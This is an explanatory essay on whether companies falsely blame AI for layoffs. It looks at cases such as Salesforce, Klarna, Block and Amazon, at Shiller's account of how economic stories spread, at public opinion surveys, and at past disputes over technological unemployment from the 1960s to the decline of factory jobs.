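Hiring managers also may not write their company's announcements, and Resume.org had a commercial interest in a striking headline. The poll is reasonable evidence that managers know AI is a popular explanation, but it cannot show how many layoffs companies have falsely blamed on AI.

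### Five companies

Salesforce has the strongest claim that AI now does work its staff used to do. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had allowed the company to reduce its support staff from 9,000 to 5,000, adding, "I need less heads." Fabian Stephany, who studies labour markets at the Oxford Internet Institute, told The Guardian that this was plausible because online customer support is close to what current AI systems can do.

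*What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford University's economic policy institute (SIEPR), describes a study in which customer-support agents at a large call centre became 15% more productive when they used an AI assistant. A gain of that size would let a company handle the same number of questions with about 13% fewer people, but Salesforce cut 44%. The rest would have to come from software that answers customers without any human help, which Salesforce says it has. Because Salesforce sells that software to other companies, Benioff's claim is also an advertisement, and the number of questions the software resolves would be better evidence than the job cuts.

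Klarna, a Swedish payments company, also said that AI could do people's work, and it stopped hiring. In May 2025, only months after praising AI's ability to replace workers, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, ended the freeze and began recruiting so that customers could always speak to a human.

Klarna was probably sincere when it blamed AI but expected too much of the software, since it later hired people for the work again. A company that uses AI as an excuse to cut people it doesn't need has no reason to replace them. Growing business could also explain Klarna's rehiring. The same reasoning applies to other companies. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) reports Forrester's claim that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, and its prediction that companies will quietly reverse half of those layoffs, abroad or at lower wages. Rehiring the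 same kind of staff in the same place suggests an honest mistake. If a company moves the work to cheaper staff abroad, it is more likely to have wanted lower wages all along.

Block is harder to classify. In February 2026 it announced a plan to cut about half its workforce, which it attributed to a smaller team using AI tools. The plan was one of the few that investors welcomed. *The AI Layoffs 2026 Reality Check*, by JobsPikr, a company that sells data on job advertisements, found that Block increased its recruiting in the second half of 2025, and that its advertisements then fell by 91.3% in the first quarter of 2026. JobsPikr argues that software gradually taking over tasks would not produce such a pattern.

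The sudden stop in Block's job advertisements makes it less likely that AI was already doing half the company's work. But we would expect a sudden stop if managers changed their minds about AI over a few months and cut jobs in anticipation of what it would do. We would also expect one if they had decided to save money and looked for a good explanation afterwards. We can't tell from the advertisements which of the two happened.

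Amazon has given several explanations for its job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected the corporate workforce to shrink "as we get efficiency gains from using AI extensively across the company". In October Amazon cut 14,000 jobs. Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said the company needed to be leaner. Jassy later attributed the cuts to "culture" and to layers of management that had built up during years of fast growth (Zillman, 2026, *'AI-washing' and 'forever layoffs'*). Amazon cut another 16,000 jobs in January 2026.

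Amazon also plans to spend more than $200 billion in 2026 on data centres and other long-term investments, 60% more than the year before, so it might have cut jobs to help pay for AI. But if each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year, an assumption for illustration, cutting them all would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the planned spending. Jassy later said that the layoffs corrected earlier overhiring and that AI was not the cause. The June memo is still relevant, because a company that expects to need fewer office staff has more reason to remove a layer of managers now. Amazon may have acted for both reasons, and its statements do not show whether it would have cut 30,000 jobs without AI.

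ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing advanced computer chips, cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 without mentioning AI, and none of the three meanings of "because of AI" applies to the cuts. Its sales had risen 16% over the previous year and its gross profit 19%. The finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company had too many layers and wanted "to make sure engineers can be engineers again".

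The signalling argument predicts ASML's openness, because the company had no weak sales to hide and could admit to having become bloated without frightening investors. The shipping company UPS had worse news but was also open about it, cutting 30,000 jobs as it ended much of its business with Amazon. Investors already knew about that loss, so blaming AI would not have fooled them.

### What a company risks by naming AI

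Even in 2026, employers have blamed AI for only about a fifth of the cuts they announced. Nearly all would blame it if doing so always helped and had no drawbacks, so most must see some drawback or think the claim would not be believable. They may also name AI more readily to investors. Fortune reported that companies attributed just over 15% of the layoffs they discussed on earnings calls for the third quarter of 2025 to AI, although those calls cover different companies from the Challenger count.

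Staff are best placed to catch a false claim, because they know which tools the company uses. David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, said that blaming AI "can certainly lead to mistrust" if workers have not seen it affect their daily tasks (Bracewell, 2026). A true claim can still frighten the people who remain. The consulting firm Mercer found that 40% of employees were worried about losing their jobs to AI in 2026, up from 28% in 2024. An executive coach quoted in *Fewer than 1 in 4 workers feel their job is safe* (Zillman, 2026) noticed that clients' worries rose whenever a big company announced layoffs, even if they did not work there. Cai, at Columbia Business School, links generative AI to more concern about job insecurity and worse ratings of chief executives among affected employees.

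Ma argues that this fear hurts companies. Ma's team measured how employees wrote about AI in Glassdoor reviews and how managers talked about it on earnings calls. The project covers more than 3,200 firms, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*. Employees' comments about AI were much more negative than their reviews in general, and job security was the worst complaint. Employees' feelings about AI were strongly associated with a firm's productivity, while managers' optimism was not. Ma concludes that layoffs blamed on AI are self-defeating because they turn staff against the tools that were supposed to make them more productive.

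The managers' result is more convincing than the employees' because it shows that enthusiasm on an earnings call is a poor guide to how well a company is doing. The employees' result has other possible explanations. Staff may like AI more at firms where the tools work well, and people at a struggling firm may complain about everything, including AI. Showing that layoffs lower productivity in this way would require following similar firms before and after an announcement.

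If Ma is right, blaming AI for job cuts mainly harms companies that really depend on AI, because they need their staff to use it willingly. They have good reason to keep quiet about AI when they cut jobs, while a company with no serious AI plans loses less by frightening its staff. Announcements that name AI could therefore include too many companies using it as an excuse and too few where it really caused the cuts.

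Public opinion also gives employers a reason not to mention AI. In a summer 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 Americans, 71% were worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Employers may therefore prefer to write "restructuring", for reasons similar to those that lead them to leave the automation box on New York's form empty.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide AI's role in this way. Resume Genius, another résumé company, surveyed 1,000 Americans who had lost their jobs in the previous two years. CPA Practice Advisor's *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (2026) reports that 22% said their employer had confirmed that AI or automation contributed, and another 31% suspected it without confirmation. Workers can be wrong about this, especially when AI is constantly in the news. But human resources executives cited in the SIEPR brief also see AI's effect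 mostly in merged roles and avoided hiring, which employers don't need to explain publicly.

American securities law should discourage false claims to investors, because it prohibits companies from misleading them about facts that matter to the share price. Shargel warned of "serious repercussions" if regulators conclude that a company did so. The risk depends heavily on the claim's wording. "AI now answers half our customers' questions" is a statement of fact that internal records could disprove. "We expect AI to allow a smaller team" is a forecast, and since 1995 federal law has protected companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts, provided they identify them as forecasts and warn investors what could go wrong. The protection does not apply to cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the regulator would still have to show that the forecast was misleading when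 the company made it.

Investors who sue must also show that the false statement cost them money, which is difficult if share prices barely react to AI layoffs. The law therefore gives companies a reason to talk about what AI will do instead of what it already does, and Cappelli noticed that wording in their announcements.

### Telling an excuse from an honest forecast

The useful evidence of whether a company was sincere in naming AI is what its managers knew and did at the time. Whether its forecast about AI comes true is a poor test, because a sincere manager can expect too much of the software, and a company that invents an AI plan in March may find by December that the tools can do the work.

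| Evidence | If the forecast is honest | If it is an excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Before the layoff | The company tried the software on the work in question | There was no trial, or managers ignored a bad result |
| Jobs that go | Mostly those whose tasks the software can handle | Spread across the company, or mostly in teams that grew too fast |
| Finances | Much like those of similar firms | Weaker sales or profits than similar firms |
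| Stated reason | The same for staff, investors and officials | Changes with the audience |
| After the layoff | Software takes over, or the company rehires when it fails | The work stops or goes to cheaper staff, and the AI plan fades away |

No single row is conclusive. A company with weak sales may also have sincere plans for AI, and an honest manager's explanation can change as the facts do. The first row is the most informative because the company cannot change it later. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, told The Guardian that if a company has no finished application, replacing a person with AI could take 18 to 24 months, "if it even works". A company that cuts a fifth of its staff without having started such a project is therefore either badly informed about AI or using it as an excuse.

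Outsiders rarely see trial results or budgets unless a lawsuit or leak reveals them, but a company could publish a summary. Schloetzer suggested that an employer cutting 500 jobs could, for example, attribute about 150 to automating specific back-office functions and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. The split would still be an estimate, but investors and staff could check whether software had taken over the named functions.

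## Why does the AI explanation spread so easily?

Blaming AI works only if listeners find the explanation believable, and most people who repeat it have never seen the company's accounts or software. Robert Shiller, a Yale economist, studies how explanations of the economy spread from person to person whether or not they are correct.

### How an economic story spreads

Shiller's book *Narrative Economics* (2019) compares popular stories to epidemics. The simplest model of an epidemic divides people into those who have not caught the disease, those passing it on and those who have recovered. For a story, these are the people who have not heard it, those telling it and those who have lost interest. The number of tellers grows as long as each one wins over, on average, more than one new teller before losing interest.

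Suppose two stories start with 100 tellers each, and each teller wins over an average of 1.2 new tellers for the first story and 0.8 for the second. After ten rounds, the first story has about 620 tellers and the second about 11, whether or not either story is true.

Small differences in how easily people can retell a story matter a great deal, and a concrete person or image helps. Economists had long known that a tax cut might, in some cases, raise revenue, but the idea became famous with the tale of Arthur Laffer drawing it as a curve on a restaurant napkin. A story also spreads more easily if people are already telling related ones. In lecture slides, Shiller (2019) calls a group of related stories a constellation. The story that AI takes jobs belongs to a very old constellation. In *Job Killer*, an extract from his book, Shiller traces the fear of labour-saving machines back to Aristotle,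 who imagined a shuttle that could weave by itself, and notes that some stories lie dormant for decades before spreading again.

The epidemic model is hard to test, because researchers can choose its rates afterwards to fit almost any rise and fall in a story's popularity. A story may also spread because it is true, since people would talk more about AI if it were destroying many jobs. The popularity of the AI explanation is therefore weak evidence for or against it.

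### One step against four

"A machine took the job" is a one-step explanation that is easy to picture. Anyone who has asked ChatGPT to write a letter has watched software do something that people do for a living.

The interest-rate explanation has more steps than the AI explanation. The Federal Reserve raises its rate, and investors and banks then want a higher return on their money. A software firm that depended on that money drops its plan for a new product. The firm never advertises the twelve jobs the product would have needed, so the people who would have been hired never learn about them.

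If each retelling has a one-in-five chance of losing any given step of an explanation, a one-step explanation survives two retellings intact 64% of the time and a four-step explanation 17% of the time.

Some of AI's effects on jobs are also indirect, as when a firm cuts staff to pay for data centres or leaves a vacancy unfilled because the remaining staff work faster with AI tools. People who think only of a machine taking over someone's job may overlook a hiring freeze caused by AI and blame AI for unrelated layoffs.

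### How households explain the economy

The most detailed evidence on how ordinary people explain the economy concerns inflation, not jobs. In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked 1,029 Americans and 111 academic economists in November 2021 to explain in their own words why inflation had risen to 6.2%. Research assistants turned each answer into a diagram, with a point for each factor and an arrow wherever the respondent said one factor had caused another. Two assistants coded each answer separately, and when one noted a factor, the other did too 88% of the time.

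| In the explanations of | Households | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of factors, including inflation itself | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Average number of causal links | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Share naming loose monetary policy | 5% | 38% |
| Share naming government spending | 17% | 50% |
| Share blaming government mismanagement | 32% | 1% |
| Share blaming price gouging | 8% | 0% |

The households' explanations were only slightly simpler. They averaged nearly three links, so people can follow more than one step, and the length of the interest-rate story cannot be the whole reason it spreads badly. The two groups differed more in the causes they chose. Households named culprits and things they had lived through, such as the pandemic (44%) and disrupted supply chains (30%). Few mentioned the central bank.

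If people explain job losses in the same way, AI has the advantage, because they can see it and can blame famous companies and executives for it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the Federal Reserve had not yet begun to raise interest rates in November 2021, and by 2023 the higher rates were obvious to anyone looking for a mortgage. An earlier study of 6,500 households and 1,500 experts, by Andre, Pizzinelli and colleagues (2022), found that people disagreed even about whether a given economic shock would raise or lower unemployment. Someone who is unsure which way a shock affects unemployment is unlikely to blame it for a lost job.

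Explanations can also change quickly. In the inflation surveys, the share of households mentioning energy rose from 12% in January 2022 to 28% in March, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Once people have an explanation, they use it to interpret news. In one experiment, Andre and colleagues led some respondents to think that government spending had caused inflation and others to think that energy had. When both groups then saw forecasts of government spending, a higher forecast raised expected inflation only in the first group. Similarly, someone who already blames AI may see a new round of technology layoffs as a sign of more to come, while someone who blames overhiring may see the end of a correction.

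### When Americans blamed foreigners instead

Americans mostly did not blame technology for the loss of factory jobs, which suggests that it is not the natural scapegoat. In *(Mis)Attributing the Causes of American Job Loss*, Mutz (2021) found that as of 2018 public discussion attributed those losses mainly to trade. Mutz also ran two experiments that varied whether people attributed job loss to trade or to automation. The attribution affected their support for international trade, how upset they were about the loss, and whether they believed tariffs could bring factory jobs back. When the loss was attributed to trade, even a single lost job heightened white Americans' sense of national superiority.

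The political scientist Nicole Wu argued in 2022 that workers threatened by automation blame foreigners instead. In a survey Wu used from the 2016 election, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology. Wu scored about 2,650 respondents by how likely computers were to take over their occupations. Those with higher scores were more opposed to immigration and new trade agreements, even after Wu controlled for education, party, ethnocentrism and import competition. The pattern also held among people such as teachers and waiters, who face hardly any competition from imports.

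That last result makes the hostility harder to explain as a reasonable response to losses from trade. But the score is a forecast of risk, and Wu did not ask people what they thought threatened their jobs. People in occupations that were already highly automated were, if anything, friendlier to free trade. Wu's data are consistent with misplaced blame but do not prove it. Mutz's experiments are stronger evidence that people's beliefs about the cause matter, because the experiments changed the attribution directly.

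In three experiments, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, told people how many jobs automation might eliminate. They remained just as opposed to immigration and trade, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) suggest this is because economic nationalists hesitate to restrict an industry in which their country leads, as the United States does in advanced automation.

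This is a mistake only if automation cost more factory jobs than trade, which economists still dispute. Axios' *China blamed for destroying U.S. manufacturing* (2018) describes research that challenged the Oxford economist Carl Frey, who replied that robots had a significant effect even after controlling for Chinese imports.

Technology is therefore not always the easiest thing to blame. When factory jobs disappeared, people could see plants close and imported goods arrive, while robots worked out of sight. Today people have chatbots on their phones but don't see the cost of capital. In 2016 politicians campaigned against trade and rarely mentioned automation, whereas now employers and AI companies name AI themselves. People could still come to blame immigrants or outsourcing for the loss of jobs that AI had taken, which would be the opposite of the mistake that critics of AI washing worry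 about.

People also seem to accept layoffs more readily when the cause is automation rather than offshoring. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the nine studies in *Collective Layoffs and Offshoring*, by Granulo, Kranzbühler and colleagues, covered more than 35,000 real and simulated cases and found that moving jobs abroad provoked a stronger backlash than automation did, especially when the company was domestic and its customers local. In an older survey of Canadians and Americans, *When are Layoffs Acceptable?*, respondents also accepted new technology as a reason for layoffs. A company that is sending work overseas thus has an extra reason to attribute its layoffs to AI. But the studies mostly concern automation in general, and people may be less accepting of layoffs attributed to generative AI now that so many fear it.

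### Who gains from each story

When General Motors announced plant closures in 2018, the company, President Trump and the unions each explained them differently. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) found that newspapers gave these explanations uneven coverage. Local papers said more about the workers and the financial press focused on the company's savings, so the explanation readers saw depended partly on which paper they read.

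Leaders of AI companies have promoted dramatic predictions of job losses. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment as high as 20%. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted the full automation of most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, according to a column by Ezra Klein in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling* that both have since walked back their timelines.

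Shiller thinks these forecasts are partly advertising. In a June 2026 essay for The New York Times, quoted in Fox Business' *Nobel economist warns AI doomsday job fears could become self-fulfilling prophecy*, he wrote that attention to a "dangerously powerful" model may help its maker "sell more wares". An employer who believes that software can do a clerk's job will pay more for it than one who thinks it only helps with the clerk's emails. But alarming forecasts also invite regulation and public hostility, and an executive who expected mass unemployment and kept quiet would deserve criticism too.

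Other people with much the same interest play down AI's effect on jobs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that some companies were AI washing their layoffs, though he added that AI was displacing some workers. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, has publicly rejected Amodei's forecast. Both sell to the same employers as Amodei does, and both need the public to tolerate data centres and the government to leave them alone. Machine Learning Times quotes a 2021 essay in which Altman expected the price of many kinds of labour to fall towards zero. This is compatible with his later remark, since the essay concerns the long run and the remark concerns the layoffs of 2026.

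Economists who work for AI companies face suspicion whatever they find, because evidence of large job losses makes the product look powerful and evidence of small ones makes it look harmless. In March 2026, Anthropic's economists reported no systematic rise in unemployment among the workers most exposed to AI, which gave little support to their chief executive's forecast. A result that embarrasses an employer deserves slightly more trust, but Anthropic also benefits if regulators are not alarmed.

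Investors in AI companies gain if people believe that software will replace much of the world's paid work, because the market for it then looks enormous. Investors in a struggling company that blames AI for its layoffs can lose money if they believe that explanation. A union can use either explanation, by demanding limits on AI if it is taking jobs or by arguing that the cuts are avoidable if AI is an excuse.

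A person's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is false, since the same interest can lead people to opposite claims. We can check Amodei's forecast against the unemployment rate, which is still far below 20%. But the forecast allowed up to five years, so it could still turn out to be right.

### What people expect and what laid-off workers report

In a Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier, but only 30% were worried about their own job. Roytburg also cites a Pew survey in which 16% expected AI to benefit society over the next 20 years and 40% expected it to cause harm.

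Pessimism about AI and jobs predates the large AI layoffs of 2026 and extends beyond the United States. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who read no political statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, while only 24% could say that chatbots work by prediction. Others read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. A pessimistic statement made people 12 percentage points more likely to mention job losses when arguing for or against government action. An optimistic one made them only 3 points less likely to do so, and a balanced one made them 5.5 points more likely. In the balanced statement, the warning seems to have had more effect than the reassurance.

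Forecasts alone may have less effect. Anil Menon and Zhang showed 2,440 American adults predictions of when very powerful AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed when they expected losses or which policies they supported. The difference may be because Battiston and colleagues gave people a story about what would happen to workers, while Menon and Zhang varied only a date.

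Some of the fear of generative AI comes from using it. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that American workers put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average. The average was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who didn't. Among similar people in the same broad occupation, using it for ten more hours a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. The most fearful users were more likely to use it for programming and mathematics, while less fearful users were more likely to use it for writing.

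The 20% is probably too high. In 2024 workers told the New York Fed that they had a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within a year. That is about 24% over two years, so a 20% risk from AI alone would leave hardly any room for other causes. The average also obscures differences among workers, as 53% of those who did not use AI at work put their risk below 5%. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job advertisements in exposed occupations, but this does not show that fears about the next two years are wrong.

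Shiller worries that the fear could itself cause job losses. People who expect to lose their jobs spend less, so businesses sell less and cut staff. By the counterfactual test, the story about AI would have caused those losses even if no software had replaced anybody. As evidence that words can affect spending, Shiller cites a study of a 1935 radio address by President Franklin Roosevelt, after which spending rose in cities where more people could hear it. Unemployment has fallen since Shiller's essay appeared, so there is no sign yet of a recession caused by fear, though fear could be contributing to the low rate of hiring.

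People can believe that AI will destroy jobs and still doubt an employer who blames it for layoffs. More than two-thirds of employees doubted that explanation in a Harris Poll for the outplacement firm INTOO, described in *69% of Employees Think ‘AI Layoffs’ Are Just an Excuse* (O'Bannon, 2026).

People who have lost their jobs rarely name AI as the cause unprompted. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, report that Gallup asked laid-off Americans who were still out of work in early 2026 to give the main reason in their own words, and 1% named AI or automation. In the Resume Genius survey, 53% knew or suspected that AI had played a part, but that survey asked about AI directly and counted any contribution, while Gallup asked an open question about the main reason. Neither figure measures how many people lost their jobs because of AI. Many of Gallup's respondents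 cited restructuring or cost-cutting, and their employers may not have told them whether AI was the reason for it.

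## Has technology been blamed for weak job markets before?

Americans were blaming machines for unemployment long before generative AI existed. The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the phrase "technological unemployment" in a 1930 essay, meaning joblessness that arises when employers learn to save labour faster than the economy finds new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary. In three later disputes, researchers tested the technology explanation against a rival one.

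### Automation and unemployment in the early 1960s

In 1953, as the Korean War ended, 2.9% of American workers were unemployed. The rate rose and fell with the economy over the next decade, but its lowest point in each recovery was higher than in the one before, and by October 1963 it was 5.6%. Meanwhile, factories installed automatic machinery, offices bought their first computers, and the number of people working on farms fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964.

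Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, argued that much of this unemployment was structural, meaning that it came from lasting changes in the economy such as new technology and the decline of old industries. He thought these changes had "twisted" the demand for labour, so that employers wanted fewer workers with little schooling and more with a lot. As evidence, he pointed to unemployment rates that were rising among less-educated workers and falling among better-educated ones. If he was right, higher government spending alone would lead to shortages of skilled workers and rising prices before unemployment fell to 4%. His *Structural unemployment without quotation marks* (1979) gives a later account of the dispute.

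In *An Answer to Arthur F. Burns*, a reply to a former chairman, President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, led by Walter Heller, attributed the growth of unemployment to "deficiencies in total demand". The council accepted that machines put people out of work but denied that they were doing so more than before. It argued that tax revenue grew faster than government spending in every recovery, which took money out of the economy and cut growth short. Its remedy was a tax cut, which ended up at $13 billion. The chairman of the Federal Reserve, William McChesney Martin, leaned toward a structural explanation. He warned that fighting structural unemployment with massive stimulus would cause inflation, according to TIME's *The Economy*.

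Edward Kalachek, working for a congressional committee, made an early attempt to test the two explanations in 1961. He reasoned that if structural change was raising unemployment, the increase should be concentrated among blue-collar workers and in goods-producing industries. He then used figures from 1948 to 1957 to calculate the unemployment rate to expect in each group in 1960. In most of the groups that looked vulnerable to technology, the actual rate was lower than expected.

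Killingsworth complained that the study tested a claim nobody had made. It looked for a sudden structural change in mid-1957, while he thought the change had been building since the war. His objection is a good one, because if machines were already displacing workers between 1948 and 1957, the figures that Kalachek treated as normal would reflect some of that displacement.

The tax cut looked like a better test. When Congress passed it early in 1964, the unemployment rate was 5.4%. The rate fell to 4.1% by the end of 1965 and reached 3.3% early in 1969. Many economists concluded that Killingsworth had been wrong, because unemployment had fallen even though the machines were still in use.

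### What the automation commission found

Congress set up a national commission to study automation when unemployment was about 5%. Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that the commission's purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". By the time it reported, in February 1966, unemployment had fallen to 3.8%, according to Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014).

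*Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, concluded that faster technological progress had not caused the persistent unemployment after the Korean War. The commission reasoned that if each worker produces more every year and the labour force also grows, the economy has to produce more to keep the same share of people in work. It expected output per hour to grow by about 2.8% a year over the next decade and the labour force by 1.9%, while working hours fell slightly. Output would therefore have to grow by more than 4% a year to stop unemployment rising.

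Technology affects only part of this sum. Output per hour in the private economy had grown by 3.2% a year since 1947, compared with 2% before, but the increase was only half a percentage point when agriculture was excluded. Growth in total output fell from 5.2% a year from 1947 to 1953 to 2.4% from 1953 to 1960. The commission calculated that an extra 0.4 percentage points of growth a year would have kept unemployment from rising in those seven years. After 1960, output grew by more than 4.5% a year, and unemployment fell even though productivity was still rising.

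The commission blamed demand for the overall level of unemployment, but it thought technology had a good deal to do with which people lost their jobs. Coal mining had lost 46% of its jobs in seven years, and many farm workers had moved to cities where nobody needed their skills. The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". New work could still be hard to find for a 50-year-old miner in a town with one mine, and the commission recommended public jobs and a minimum income for people in that position.

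### Why the 1960s test was not clean

Congress cut taxes in 1964, but several other things changed before 1969. The Vietnam War took young men out of the civilian labour force and led others to enrol in college. Killingsworth estimated that this had lowered the unemployment rate by 0.9 percentage points by 1969. In 1965 the government began to count people in certain job and training programmes as employed, and it also expanded those programmes, which lowered the rate by another 0.5 points. Another change of definition in 1967 lowered it by 0.2. Together these changes account for 1.6 of the 2.1 points by which unemployment fell, and Killingsworth estimated that without them the rate would have been about 4.9%.

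Killingsworth was defending his own side of the debate, and his corrections apply to 1969. Unemployment had already fallen by 1.3 points by the end of 1965, before the second change of definition and most of the wartime troop build-up. He also found that defence industries supplied about half of the new blue-collar jobs between 1965 and 1968. This weakens the claim that the tax cut alone was responsible, but it supports the broader case for demand, since factories hired blue-collar workers once there was enough demand for their products. Killingsworth's stronger evidence is that employment of less-educated men fell even during the boom, as his theory predicted.

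Weak demand probably explains most of the rise in unemployment, and technology helps explain which workers it affected. Economists' opinions changed more than the evidence did. In 1963, when unemployment was 5.6%, the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers told senators that structural problems would not prevent it from falling to 4%. In 1978, when unemployment was 5.7%, a later chairman said the data increasingly showed that the government had to attack specific structural problems.

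### Skills, computers and the slow recovery after 2008

The argument returned after the financial crisis. Unemployment rose from 4.4% in the spring of 2007 to 10% in October 2009, then fell very slowly. In their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT argued that technology was the root of the trouble. They wrote that the country was in "the early throes of a Great Restructuring" rather than a mere recession (quoted in Econlib, 2011).

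Others blamed a mismatch between the unemployed and the available jobs, which technology might or might not have caused. Narayana Kocherlakota, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, made this case in an August 2010 speech, *Inside the FOMC*. Unemployment normally falls when employers advertise more jobs. Over the previous year the job openings rate had risen by about a fifth, yet unemployment had gone up slightly. Kocherlakota calculated that if the old relationship had held, unemployment would have been about 6.5% instead of 9.5%. He argued that low interest rates could not fix the difference because the Federal Reserve cannot turn construction workers into factory workers.

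Lazear and Spletzer (2012), in *The United States Labor Market*, tested this by measuring mismatch directly. They reasoned that if unemployed people had the wrong skills, some industries would have many job seekers and few vacancies while others had the reverse. Their index is

M = ½ × Σ |Uᵢ − λVᵢ| ÷ U

where Uᵢ is the number of unemployed people who last worked in industry i, Vᵢ is the number of vacancies there, U is total unemployment, and λ is the number of unemployed people per vacancy in the whole economy. M is the share of the unemployed who would have to switch industry for every industry to have the same ratio.

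Suppose construction has 80 unemployed workers and 20 vacancies, and health care has 20 unemployed workers and 30 vacancies. There are 100 unemployed people for 50 vacancies, so λ is 2. For both industries to have that ratio, construction would need 40 job seekers and health care 60, so 40 of the 100 people would have to move and M is 0.4. If a recession then doubles unemployment in both industries, λ rises to 4 and M stays at 0.4. The index therefore doesn't change when a slump raises unemployment in every industry by the same proportion, and rises only when the fit between workers and jobs gets worse.

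Lazear and Spletzer found that their mismatch index, M, rose from 0.14 in January 2007 to 0.32 in April 2009, during the recession. By late 2011 it was back at its earlier level, although there were still nearly twice as many unemployed people as in 2007. Their index for occupations had also returned to its starting point. Even health and education, which had slightly more vacancies than job seekers in 2006, had about twice as many job seekers as vacancies in 2011, so a builder who retrained as a nurse would still have faced a shortage of jobs. They concluded that the rise in unemployment was mostly cyclical, meaning that it came from the recession and would fade as the economy recovered.

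They also offered an explanation for Kocherlakota's puzzle. Employers advertise jobs some time before they fill them, so vacancies rise before unemployment falls, as they had after earlier recessions. Employers may also have posted vacancies they were in no hurry to fill. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Supply and Demand*, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed somewhat more of the increase in unemployment to mismatch, but at most a third.

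The index is a good test of mismatch but a poor test of Brynjolfsson and McAfee's claim, because they thought information technology was affecting a wide range of industries at once. A technology that removed jobs everywhere would raise unemployment in every industry, as a recession does, and the index would hardly change. Lazear and Spletzer also used only 12 broad industries and nine groups of occupations, so the index would miss a bank that had dismissed its tellers and needed programmers.

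Further evidence against the technology explanation came from Slate (2013), which pointed out that the country had three-quarters of a million more bank tellers, bookkeepers and sales clerks in 2009 than in 1999, despite cash machines, accounting software and online shops. Employment in those occupations might still have grown faster without the technology.

Unemployment had fallen to 6.7% by early 2014, when Kocherlakota expected it to settle at just over 5% in the long run, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed's Kocherlakota* (2014). Rothstein (2015) was still comparing the case for temporary weakness with the case for a "new normal". By September 2019 the official rate was 3.5%, lower than before the crisis, after a decade in which computers had become much more capable. In his post *Two Kinds of Monetary Policymaking Errors*, Kocherlakota (2016) conceded that his worries about mismatch had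 been "largely misplaced".

Low unemployment rules out the claim that computers had permanently raised the rate to anything like 8% or 9%. Lazear and Spletzer note that people made a similar claim in the early 1980s, when unemployment reached 10.8%, and dropped it once the rate fell below 6% later in the decade. Technology may still have cost some people their jobs, because the unemployment rate doesn't count those who stop looking for work or find worse jobs than the ones they lost. Employers may also automate more during recessions, in which case the effects of technology and recession overlap.

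### The factory jobs lost after 2000

American manufacturing lost 3.4 million jobs between 2000 and 2007, a fifth of the total, and nearly 5 million by 2016. Most of the public blamed trade. Many economists and journalists blamed automation, pointing out that inflation-adjusted factory output had grown almost as fast as the rest of the private economy for decades. They argued that if factories were making more with fewer people, machines must have replaced the workers, just as tractors had replaced farmhands.

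Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, showed that people had misread the statistic. Most of the growth in output came from one industry, computers and electronic products, which accounts for only about 13% of the value that manufacturing adds. That industry's output appears to have grown so fast because statisticians count a better product as more output. If buyers will pay 15% more for this year's computer because it is faster, then 100 new computers count as 115 old ones.

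Suppose a factory employs 100 workers and builds 1,000 computers a year. The next year it employs 90 workers and builds 900 computers, each 15% better. Official output, which is adjusted for quality, rises to 1,035, so the factory seems to have produced more with 10% fewer workers. But each worker still builds ten computers, and no machine has replaced anyone. The factory is building fewer computers with fewer workers, perhaps because some production moved to Asia.

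Houseman thinks the adjustment is correct because a faster computer is worth more. The mistake is to treat the result as a measure of how much factories make or how automated they are. Her figures compare growth in manufacturing output with growth in the whole private sector, before and after removing computers from both.

| Period | Manufacturing growth as a share of private-sector growth | The same without computers |
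|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1979 | 99% | 94% |
| 1979 to 2000 | 97% | 45% |
| 2000 to 2016 | 63% | 12% |

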